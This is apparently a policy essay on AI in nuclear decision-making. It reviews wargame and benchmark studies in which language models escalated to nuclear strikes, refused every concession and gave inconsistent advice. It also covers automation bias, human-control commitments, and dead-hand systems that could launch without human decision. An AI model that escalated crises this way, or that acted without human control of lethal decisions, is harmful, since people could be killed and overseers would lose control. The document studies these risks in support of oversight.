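The last column covers three cases of all-out war, only one of which was a deliberate choice. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing said the side that struck first would probably survive. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose less severe actions, and the accident rule raised them to all-out war. In one of these, it had picked the second most severe option, where even the smallest accident meant all-out war, and a human leader who went that far would have no margin for error either.

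Nuclear moves usually did not make the opponent back down. Of 268 such moves, only a quarter were followed by a less severe action from the opponent on the next turn.

### What the 95 per cent means

Press reports, such as Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), said that AI used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. In Payne's paper, 95 per cent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and also the share in which at least one side crossed the tactical threshold. Each works out at 20 of the 21 games. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), put the signalling figure in its headline and quoted Payne on tactical use further down.

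The press figure therefore matches one of Payne's, but it is easy to misunderstand. AI Frontiers, for example, says that the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". The figure is the share of games in which either player crossed the threshold at least once. Games averaged nearly 16 turns, or about 31 moves between the two players. If each move had an independent 9 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, about 95 per cent of games that long would include a crossing. The moves weren't independent, but the calculation shows how a fairly uncommon choice can occur in almost every game.

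The count in *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) may also include some threats, because it covers every move at or above the first tactical strike, and two of the options above that strike are threats to destroy cities. In one game Claude made such a threat and described it as "staying below actual nuclear use". Excluding these threats would not change the broad result, since Payne writes that battlefield nuclear weapons were used in almost all the games.

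### Deadlines and concessions

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had won outright by the deadline, the side holding more territory won, but half of these twelve games ended well before then. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. It lost every game against another model without a deadline, and won three-quarters of its games with one.

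The deadline may not explain all of this, because the scenarios also differed. One briefing with a deadline said that defeat meant the leaders' imprisonment or execution and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the two effects can't be fully separated, but reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline GPT-5.2 held back even when told that survival depended on striking first. If the deadline is the main cause, a model that passed a safety test without one could behave quite differently in a warning crisis, when a president planning to launch before the warheads land has only minutes to decide.

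Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The mildest action the models chose was returning all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of moves. When models tried to de-escalate, they used less force but conceded nothing. Real leaders sometimes do make concessions, as Kennedy did in 1962 when he secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

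### Forecasting the other side

For the job Peters has in mind, the models' forecasts matter more than their moves. Payne scored each action on a scale from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, which the models never saw. Between half and two-thirds of each model's forecasts fell within 50 points of what the opponent did. The forecasts look fairly good on average, but that margin is generous. A large military exercise scores 40 and strikes deep inside enemy territory score 90, so a forecast that confused them would count as accurate.

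The models' worst prediction errors came at the most critical moments. In one deadline game, after GPT-5.2 had held back for many turns, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional effort. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. Gemini had missed this even though its own reasoning mentioned that GPT-5.2 was losing credibility by failing to act on its threats. Human analysts can make the same mistake, but a model that makes it would mislead a leader at the point in a crisis when good advice matters most.

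GPT-5.2 made the same kind of error in the games without deadlines, repeatedly underestimating how aggressive its opponents would be. Payne thinks it expected them to be as restrained as it was. He suspects that training it to produce answers people rate as harmless made it less likely to escalate, though he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, making a model safer as an adviser could make it worse at playing the enemy. A government might want a cautious model to recommend actions and a much less cautious one to predict an aggressive opponent.

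### The same question asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that comes closer to the work of an adviser, because it asks models to recommend an action to a government. The researchers worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The rest were divided equally among arms control, stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and deciding whether to acquire them. The researchers varied the countries and added sentences to the scenarios, then gave every version to eight American and Chinese models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

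In the escalation scenarios, each model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The two nuclear options together made up between 8 per cent of answers, for ERNIE, and 23 per cent, for GLM, both Chinese models. Random choice would have produced 40 per cent. Almost all the nuclear answers were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers and none of Claude's.

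Even a rate below 2 per cent can add up to a substantial risk over the many decisions in a crisis. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of recommending nuclear use each time officials consulted it, and they consulted it 31 times, the chance that it would do so at least once would be about 47 per cent.

Inconsistent answers may be a bigger problem for anyone who wants advice. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42 per cent. Two officials who asked DeepSeek the same question a minute apart could get opposite advice on whether to threaten nuclear war.

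Part of the variation is deliberate, because the researchers left the models' usual randomness on and shuffled the order of the options, although the order seemed to matter little in the escalation scenarios. Engineers could turn the randomness down to get the same answer more often, but the official would then see one firm recommendation and not know that the model could nearly as easily have given another. Asking the model many times and reporting the spread of answers would be more honest.

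A model can be consistent without being restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, with all five runs agreeing on 72 per cent of prompts. It recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other.

Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so nobody knows how human experts would compare. Five experienced officials might well disagree on more than half of these questions too, but a government knows when its officials disagree because they argue with each other.

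### Countries and wording

The models' advice varied considerably with the country they were advising, although the situations were otherwise identical. Averaged across the models, a nuclear option made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States, the lowest share.

This is not necessarily bias. Pakistan's strategy relies on threatening early nuclear use to deter a conventional invasion, so an adviser that took this into account would recommend nuclear threats more often. The models did draw on such knowledge. In a small sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But a model may also have absorbed a caricature of North Korea from what outsiders have written about it. An American planner who asked it to predict Pyongyang's next move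 would then get a conventional American opinion and could mistake it for independent evidence.

Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by adding a sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and did not change significantly for the other five models. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly. These effects are smaller than the effect of changing the country, but they still matter because a frightened official would be quite likely to write that the nation's survival was at stake. The language a model reasons in may also matter. The researchers cite a 2026 study by R. Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear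 strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

A model's answers to one kind of question also poorly predicted its answers to another. Claude was among the least forceful models on questions about crises, but it refused arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models did.

### Do simulated crises tell us anything?

The most serious criticism of Payne's tournament is that its rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and it gained more when the difference in severity was larger. A player that made concessions while its opponent didn't would therefore lose territory every time. Territory decided the winner, and the number of people killed did not affect the score. The briefings also discouraged concessions, warning that allies would defect or rivals would take advantage if the leader backed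 down. Under these conditions, refusing to concede may show only that the models followed the game's incentives.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small experiment that supports this criticism. League and Dawson set two AI players with nuclear weapons against each other in a border dispute, gave neither a goal and let them propose any move. The two sides made some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When one side was given extra tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

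They ran each version only a few times and say they can't identify the cause. Their set-up differed from Payne's in two ways, since it left out goals and allowed free moves. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) instead blame the text that models learn from, which they consider "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies". Both explanations could be true, since a model might know far more ways to threaten an enemy than to reassure one, but make those threats only when told to win.

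Other simulations have had milder results. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, reports that nuclear use in its author's AI simulations was usually limited, and that most simulations ended in stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining.

Both of the big 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It crossed the tactical threshold in all of Payne's deadline games but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its benchmark answers. Because the model was the same, much of that gap must come from differences between the tests, including how many chances the model had to choose nuclear use. Claude looked the most aggressive of Payne's three models by one measure but among the most restrained of the benchmark's eight, though the two studies tested different versions of it.

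Multiple-choice questions leave out things that real advisers suggest, such as a private message or a request for more information. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their prompts with "none of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 19 per cent of the answers on escalation and in 14 of the 24 on arms control, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Across all subjects, the models offered 40 alternatives. Most combined or qualified the listed options, and only one had a nuclear element. The original options therefore made the models look somewhat cruder than they are.

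People also start nuclear wars in wargames. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame whose players escalated to a nuclear exchange. The game was useful because it shocked the participants and helped turn American policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled, but nobody treated it as a measurement of how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons.

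The AI studies can't give that rate either. They do show that a model's advice can change a great deal with its instructions, which is a reason not to use one even if the critics are right about the rules. An officer who asks a model how to end a war on favourable terms is giving it much the same instruction that led to nuclear use in League and Dawson's third game, probably without realising it.

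The tested models are also out of date. Payne's version of Claude dates from May 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models than any tested. No comparable public test of the newest models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. They may be steadier and better at spotting a way out of a crisis, but better reasoning alone would not determine how a model acts when its instructions reward winning. The old results therefore don't describe the new models, but they are a reason to test them.

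### Would a leader listen?

AI Frontiers argues that most of this research addresses the wrong question. It says politicians are confident in their own judgement and would not defer to a machine on a Supreme Court nomination, let alone on nuclear war. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 published requests by the Chinese armed forces for AI products, none of which was for making nuclear decisions.

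This is a good argument against the idea that a president would do whatever a chatbot recommends, but it is weaker when the chatbot advises staff several levels below the president. A president under attack chooses from options that others have prepared, and may never notice if a planner's software has left out the option of waiting. Tired or rushed staff are also prone to automation bias.

Some of the reply comes from AI Frontiers itself, which notes that leaders under pressure tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear, and that many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis came in the early days and were later dropped. If first ideas matter that much, so does the software that drafts them, and it could help by presenting a way out of the crisis at the start. Payne's models would have been poor at this under the rules they played by, but nobody has shown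 that a model told to look for concessions could not find them.

### An experiment that would help

None of these studies tests whether people make better decisions with an AI adviser than without one, and no published trial seems to have done so for a nuclear crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, from a related field, used a series of wargames to study how people with at least ten years' experience in national security handle a crisis between nuclear powers that use AI. It varied what the players knew.

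A proper trial could randomly assign similar players to three groups that face the same crises. The first would have no adviser, and the second would have a language model. The third would have a human assistant with the same documents as the model, because any adviser might help simply by making people stop and think.

The hardest part is defining a better decision. Counting nuclear launches would not be enough, because an adviser that always recommended surrender would score perfectly. The designers could instead set the opponent's intentions in advance and hide them from the players. In some crises the opponent would be preparing to attack, and in others it would be running an exercise or acting out of fear. Researchers could then measure how accurately each group judged those intentions, how many options it considered, and how often it took a dangerous step because of a false belief.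 They should also make the adviser confidently wrong in some crises to see whether anyone notices.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that teams without an adviser took a dangerous step by mistake in 20 per cent of crises, and that a good adviser halved that rate. If each team played once, researchers would need about 200 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standards. Few wargames have nearly that many teams. League and Dawson complain that most games described as analytic are too small and lack proper controls, and that games encourage players to act when real leaders might wait.

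A government would learn little about rare failures even from a trial with 200 teams. If an adviser gave disastrous advice once in every 1,000 crises, the chance of this happening during the trial would be less than one in five.

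## What human control of a launch decision requires

Nearly every government that has spoken about AI and nuclear weapons says that a human must decide whether to use the weapons. Lin describes an alarming case that meets this condition. Software collects the data from satellites and radars, concludes that an attack is under way and sends the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. No officer takes part at any stage. The leader can accept or reject the recommendation, so a human is in the loop, but everything the leader knows about the attack comes from the same software. The American officers who doubted NORAD's display in 1979 could compare it with other sensor data, which the leader in Lin's case does not have.

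### Formal and effective control

A person has formal control of a weapon if nobody can fire it without that person's agreement. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, describes this kind of control. It requires a human operator's "selection and authorization" before the weapon engages a target. The leader Lin describes would meet this definition.

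Control is effective only if the person is more likely to reject a false warning than a true one. Suppose an exercise gives a leader 100 true warnings of attack and 100 false ones. A leader who believes 95 of each adds nothing to the software except delay. One who tossed a coin would reject half of the false warnings, but also half of the true ones. A leader who believed 95 of the true warnings and only 10 of the false ones would be exercising judgement. (The test has to count what the leader believes, not whether the leader orders a launch, because a leader might reasonably decide not to fire even if the attack is real.)

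To do well on such a test, a leader needs information that did not come from the system. Advisers can't supply it if they have all read the same AI summary. Shanahan, a retired general who ran Project Maven and then the Pentagon's AI centre, adds in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading. He writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and that a very large number of ordinary military networks feed into them or could.

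The leader also needs enough time to ask a question and get an answer. Blair's schedule leaves an American president about seven minutes in total. Faster analysis could add to that time, but only if the procedures reserve the saved minutes for checking.

Competence to make a launch decision is partly technical, because someone has to know what kinds of mistakes the software makes. Lin thinks it is also moral, because wisdom, compassion and mercy have a part in the decision, and people who feel no horror at nuclear war are probably not the best ones to make it.

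The last requirement is real freedom to refuse. An American president has it in law, but may not feel free if every prepared option is an attack and advisers say the country's missiles will soon be destroyed. Officers further down the chain of command have much less freedom. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to command a missile crew, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. It had a reason, since an enemy might risk an attack if it thought crews would stop to debate their orders. But if crews can't question an order, the doubts have to come from the people who assess the warning and advise the president.

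Diplomats have worked out similar requirements for conventional autonomous weapons. A 2024 UN report, which Su and colleagues summarise, says that operators need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and must be able to change its mission, interrupt it or switch it off. A president can't interrupt a ballistic missile in flight, so all human control has to come before launch.

### How readily people follow a computer

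Experiments on automation bias suggest that people often fail to use independent information even when they can see it. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did a simulated flying task using gauges that were always right. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not flag a problem, the students who had it responded correctly only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

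Professional experience did not prevent this error. In a simulator study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested about two dozen airline pilots. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although the other instruments looked normal. Afterwards, about two-thirds of them remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared. An officer who misremembered a missile warning in the same way might sincerely report that a radar had confirmed it when it had not.

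The largest experiment, which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, many received a suggestion, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied how trustworthy the adviser seemed and measured how often people switched.

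People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore move a sceptical government official into the group most prone to this bias.

These results may not carry over to a nuclear crisis. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were ordinary members of the public who faced no consequences for a wrong answer. Fear of starting a nuclear war could make a president far more sceptical. Saltini and Pan (2024) point out in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that operators can also distrust a system so much that they hesitate when the warning is real.

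The missile-warning officers of 1979 and 1980 had seen their equipment fail, which gave them another advantage over Skitka's students. If an AI made false alarms ten times rarer, officers would get only a tenth of the practice at rejecting them.

### A crew that trusted the computer and a crew that misread it

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile heading for the battery. A British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that the electronic identification that should have marked the Tornado as friendly had not worked. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their main communications equipment was still on its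 way from the United States, so they could not easily find out what neighbouring units saw. The inquiry also found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, again after the system mistook an aircraft for a missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that allied aircraft had flown some 41,000 missions among about 60 Patriot batteries. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. The board recommended giving the operators more control.

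The crew in Kuwait had formal control and almost nothing else. They had one minute, little outside information and training that discouraged doubt.

The crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988 even though the ship's computer had correct information about it. On 3 July the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, and some believed that it had sent a code used by Iranian fighters. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off, killing all 290 people aboard.

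The Navy's investigators concluded that under stress the crew had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. The equipment also made the mistake easier, because it showed altitude as a number on a small separate display, and an operator had to compare successive readings to work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. A display showing that the aircraft was climbing might have saved the airliner.

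In both Kuwait and the *Vincennes* case, the machine measured the aircraft's movements well enough. The fatal error was in judging what the aircraft was, which the Patriot's software did in Kuwait and the crew did on the *Vincennes*. Telling crews to trust the computer less would therefore have helped in Kuwait but would have been the wrong lesson for the *Vincennes*. Operators would have more effective control if their screens separated measurements from inferences. A missile warning display, for example, should never present "a satellite has detected five heat sources" and "the United States is under attack" as a single finding.

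### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise, made in a paper for a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), is the broadest so far. The word "informing" extends it to the intelligence and warning that a leader receives. Shanahan notes that the paper never mentions AI, but its wording is general enough to cover AI.

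The best-known promise, made by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024, is narrower. It affirms "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and Lin's automated chain would be compatible with that wording.

A month later Congress adopted section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025. It states that AI should not weaken the rule that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires "positive human actions". This covers what happens after the president decides, but not the warning that led to the decision. That statement of policy carries no penalty or reporting duty. The Arms Control Association's list of commitments, last reviewed in July 2026, cites no later American statute.

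Several governments restated their positions in national reports for the 2026 NPT review conference. The Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions". France referred to the 2022 paper. Russia said, in an unofficial translation, that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". The conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so these remain separate national statements.

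India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". In October it acknowledged at the UN that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", but again applied its principle of human control only to the decision to use the weapons, according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with*. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions". It has also endorsed the Blueprint for Action, the outcome of a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI, which repeats the 2022 wording about informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons.

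| Promise | Does it cover the launch decision? | Does it cover the information behind it? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| Britain's defence AI strategy, 2022 | Yes, as "human political control" | Not explicitly |
| United States and China, 2024 | Yes | No |
| Section 1638, United States, 2024 | Only how people carry it out | No |
| China's arms control white paper, 2025 | In general terms | Not explicitly |
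| United States' NPT report, 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Russia's NPT report, 2026 | Yes | Unclear |
| India, 2026 | Yes | No |
| Pakistan | Yes | Only through the 2024 Blueprint |
| Israel and North Korea | No known promise | No known promise |

In October 2025 Su and colleagues counted Russia and India among the states without a clear official position, so the gap has narrowed since then. But Russia's commitment may be less firm than its report suggests. The commander of its land-based missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing the human who decides on nuclear use was "currently impractical", which leaves room for a later change. Russia also opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them.

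Even the broad promises are hard to interpret. "All actions critical to informing" a decision might mean that an officer must check each important conclusion against the original data, or only that an officer reads the computer's conclusion aloud. It can't mean that a person must perform every such action, because computers have turned radar returns into tracks since the 1950s. The American wording of 2026 drops the phrase "all actions critical to", and having one person in the briefing chain might satisfy what is left. The text doesn't rule this out, though there is no sign that the administration intended it. Su and colleagues find that no state has fully explained which actions must stay under human control.

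Some governments without nuclear weapons dislike the principle itself. An early draft of a 2023 American declaration on military AI included the sentence on human control, but the final version left it out. According to Su and colleagues, officials from non-nuclear states had objected in private that the sentence might seem to legitimise nuclear war as long as a human ordered it.

### The vote at the United Nations

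On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", whether or not they contain AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that bar these systems from initiating a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own, and to explain how they implement those policies. The resolution goes well beyond the Biden and Xi statement, and Lin's automated chain would probably violate it. Like other Assembly resolutions of this kind, the resolution is not legally binding.

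The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the text or abstained, which means China abstained.

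The United States, Britain and France, the three governments with the broadest promise, oddly voted against a resolution asking for much the same thing. The United States said it opposed a companion resolution, on military AI in general, because it could lead to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). That objection would also apply to the nuclear resolution. It doesn't explain the British and French votes, because those countries neither opposed the companion resolution nor abstained on it. They may have objected to the nuclear resolution's call to disclose how they control their systems, or to its opening statement that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons guarantees safety. A government could reject the resolution for either reason and still keep its promise.

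Talks have continued without producing rules. In June 2026 governments held a three-day "informal exchange" in Geneva, the first UN-run discussion of military AI (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). At a meeting in December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states boycotted the meeting (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure*).

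### Firebreaks

*AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Association, *Arms Control Today*, November 2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls for nuclear-armed states to hold technical talks on one possible safeguard, automated "firebreaks" in their command systems to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

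Kimball does not specify a design, but in a simple one, an AI that plans conventional attacks might send its orders through a separate program with a fixed list of forbidden targets, such as missile-warning radars. The program would block any order to attack a listed target until a named officer approved it. Engineers could write the program as ordinary rules and test it thoroughly, because it would not have to judge anyone's intentions. The list would have gaps, for the same reason that any list of satellites with a nuclear role would.

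A firebreak could also separate nuclear command systems from conventional ones. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that the Pentagon plans to integrate the two, and that misconfigured software meant for conventional operations could then cause accidental nuclear use. Keeping them apart would remove that danger, but it would require duplicate equipment and make coordination slower.

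American stock exchanges use a similar device, halting trading for 15 minutes if the market falls by 7 per cent so that people have time to find out whether the fall has a real cause. A 15-minute pause would be acceptable in most conventional operations, but it is twice the time that a president has to decide under launch on warning. A firebreak also cannot correct a false belief. In Lin's hard case, the software gives a false warning to a leader who then acts on it, and the software itself takes no action that a firebreak could block.

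Shanahan's proposal is more useful for that problem, although it is modest. He wants American national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. With such a label, staff would know which claims to check first, although the president still would not know whether the assessment was right. Labels lose their value if they appear on everything, as they soon might, so each would have to list which claims rest on AI and what else supports them.

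Kimball also recommends that states move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. This would give leaders more time than any of the other measures, and it requires no software changes.

### Fail-safe reviews and a number to aim for

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic inspection of a state's nuclear and related systems, intended to minimise the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States conducted one under legislation passed in 2021. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct new reviews that account for AI, because earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

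A government can begin such a review without waiting for a treaty or trusting a rival, and reviewers can follow information from the sensor to the president. But they would have trouble finding the right staff. The Nuclear Threat Initiative observes that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. Reviews also go out of date, because a developer may replace a model several times a year and each new version may fail in new ways. Some checks would therefore have to follow every update. The regular reports by military officials and independent audits that Kimball calls for would help fill the gaps between reviews.

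Saltini and Pan would go further and set a numerical limit on the risk of accidental nuclear launch. They argue that without one, promises to keep a human in the loop give "little more than an illusion of safety". They base their proposal on the regulation of nuclear power stations. In 1986 American regulators set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation, and engineers estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails. Saltini and Pan suggest a limit of 1 in 10 million per year for accidental launch.

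To see how the method works, suppose that AI produces a false report of an attack once every ten years. Automatic checks miss 1 in 100 of these reports, officers miss 1 in 100 of those that remain, and the leader acts on 1 in 10 of the rest:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in 1 million per year

That is ten times the proposed limit. If the officers come to rely on the automatic checks and miss half of what the checks let through, the risk rises fiftyfold to 1 in 20,000 per year, even though the number of humans in the loop is the same.

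The calculation treats the human as one safeguard among several, and somebody has to measure how good that safeguard is. Its weakness is that the numbers for human behaviour would be little better than guesses. Saltini and Pan accept that the technique handles human and organisational failings poorly and that states may find the risk impossible to quantify. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile because it would expose how little the existing promises guarantee. However, a government might present an invented number as proof of safety, and outsiders could not check it.

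Armed forces could test their own people instead of relying on guesses. Airport scanners sometimes show staff a fake image of a weapon to see whether they notice it. Exercises could test missile-warning crews, and the officials who would brief a president, in a similar way by mixing false AI assessments with true ones. Their superiors would learn how often people caught the errors, and whether they did so by checking other data or by luck. The exercises would have to run on equipment with no connection to the live system, because otherwise they could cause another false alarm like the one in 1979.

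## The case for ruling out automated nuclear response

Governments that promise human control over a nuclear launch rarely say what should happen if an attack kills the people in control. The Soviet Union worried enough about this to build Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a system that could arrange retaliation if contact with Moscow was lost. Two American writers have since proposed a more automated system. The case for prohibiting such systems is good, but it is stronger against some designs than others, and stronger for the United States than for a country whose weapons and leaders are easy to destroy.

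### How Perimeter worked

The fullest public accounts come from interviews that journalists, above all David Hoffman, held with former Soviet officers and designers. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, summarise the central steps. Put together, the sequence was roughly this:

1. In a grave crisis, the Soviet leadership switched the system on.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
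3. If they detected one, the system checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked.
4. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead too, and passed the authority to launch to duty officers in a protected bunker.
5. If the officers decided to fire, they launched command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

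People therefore acted at the beginning and near the end, which is why *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) calls Perimeter "semiautomated". On this account, it was not a fully automated nuclear response, because no missiles would fire unless the officers chose to launch. Hoffman reports that the Soviet Union considered leaving the officers out and decided against it.

Other accounts omit the officers. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes the remaining missiles launching once sensors detect flashes and radioactivity. The confusion may come partly from the last step, since the command rockets would need no further human help once the officers had launched them.

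It is also unclear how much the officers could have decided. They would have known that there had been a nuclear explosion and that Moscow was not answering, with few ways to learn more. They had formal control, but their effective control would have depended on their orders and on whether they felt free to wait an hour and try the radio again.

The system probably still exists. Reader Supported News reports that the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and that a former commander said in 2018 that it had "even been improved". Russia has published no description of the improvements, so outsiders can't tell whether the officers still make the final decision.

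### Why a government might want one

An attacker might hope to escape retaliation through what strategists call decapitation, which means killing the few people who can order a strike and cutting their links to the missiles. A dead hand, a system that retaliates anyway, removes that hope. The political scientist Nathan Orlando opposes letting AI launch weapons. In his article "Salvific User Error" (*Survival*, 2026), he nevertheless identifies certainty as the main attraction of a dead hand, according to a summary by the Russian-language news outlet RTVI. The strikes still go ahead if some part of the command chain fails.

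The most serious argument for a dead hand is that it can make it easier for leaders to wait. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, told interviewers that it was partly meant to restrain hot-headed leaders. A leader who receives an ambiguous warning and fears being killed before giving an order has a reason to fire immediately. If retaliation will follow in any case, the leader can switch the system on and wait to see whether any warheads explode, so a false alarm would pass without a launch.

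The last argument comes from Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to develop the theory of nuclear bargaining. A threat of nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling argued that a state can threaten to raise the risk of war without threatening to start one deliberately. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recall his example of two climbers roped together in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their paper. Neither climber can believably threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, and the other may give in before somebody slips.

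In the game of chicken described earlier, even a 1 per cent chance that the other driver would keep going was about enough to make swerving the better choice. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window raises that chance to nearly 100 per cent. Automating a nuclear response would be the military equivalent, because software has no fear of death and doesn't weigh the consequences unless somebody programs it to, so an enemy can't count on it to back down.

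The threat of automated retaliation deters only if the other side knows about it and can still back down. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and it became public in the West only in 1993, so it can have done little to frighten American leaders during the Cold War. Any calming effect would have been on the Soviet side.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

The best-known proposal for automated nuclear response came from two specialists in nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), they argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president at most six minutes to decide, and might destroy the command system before an order got out.

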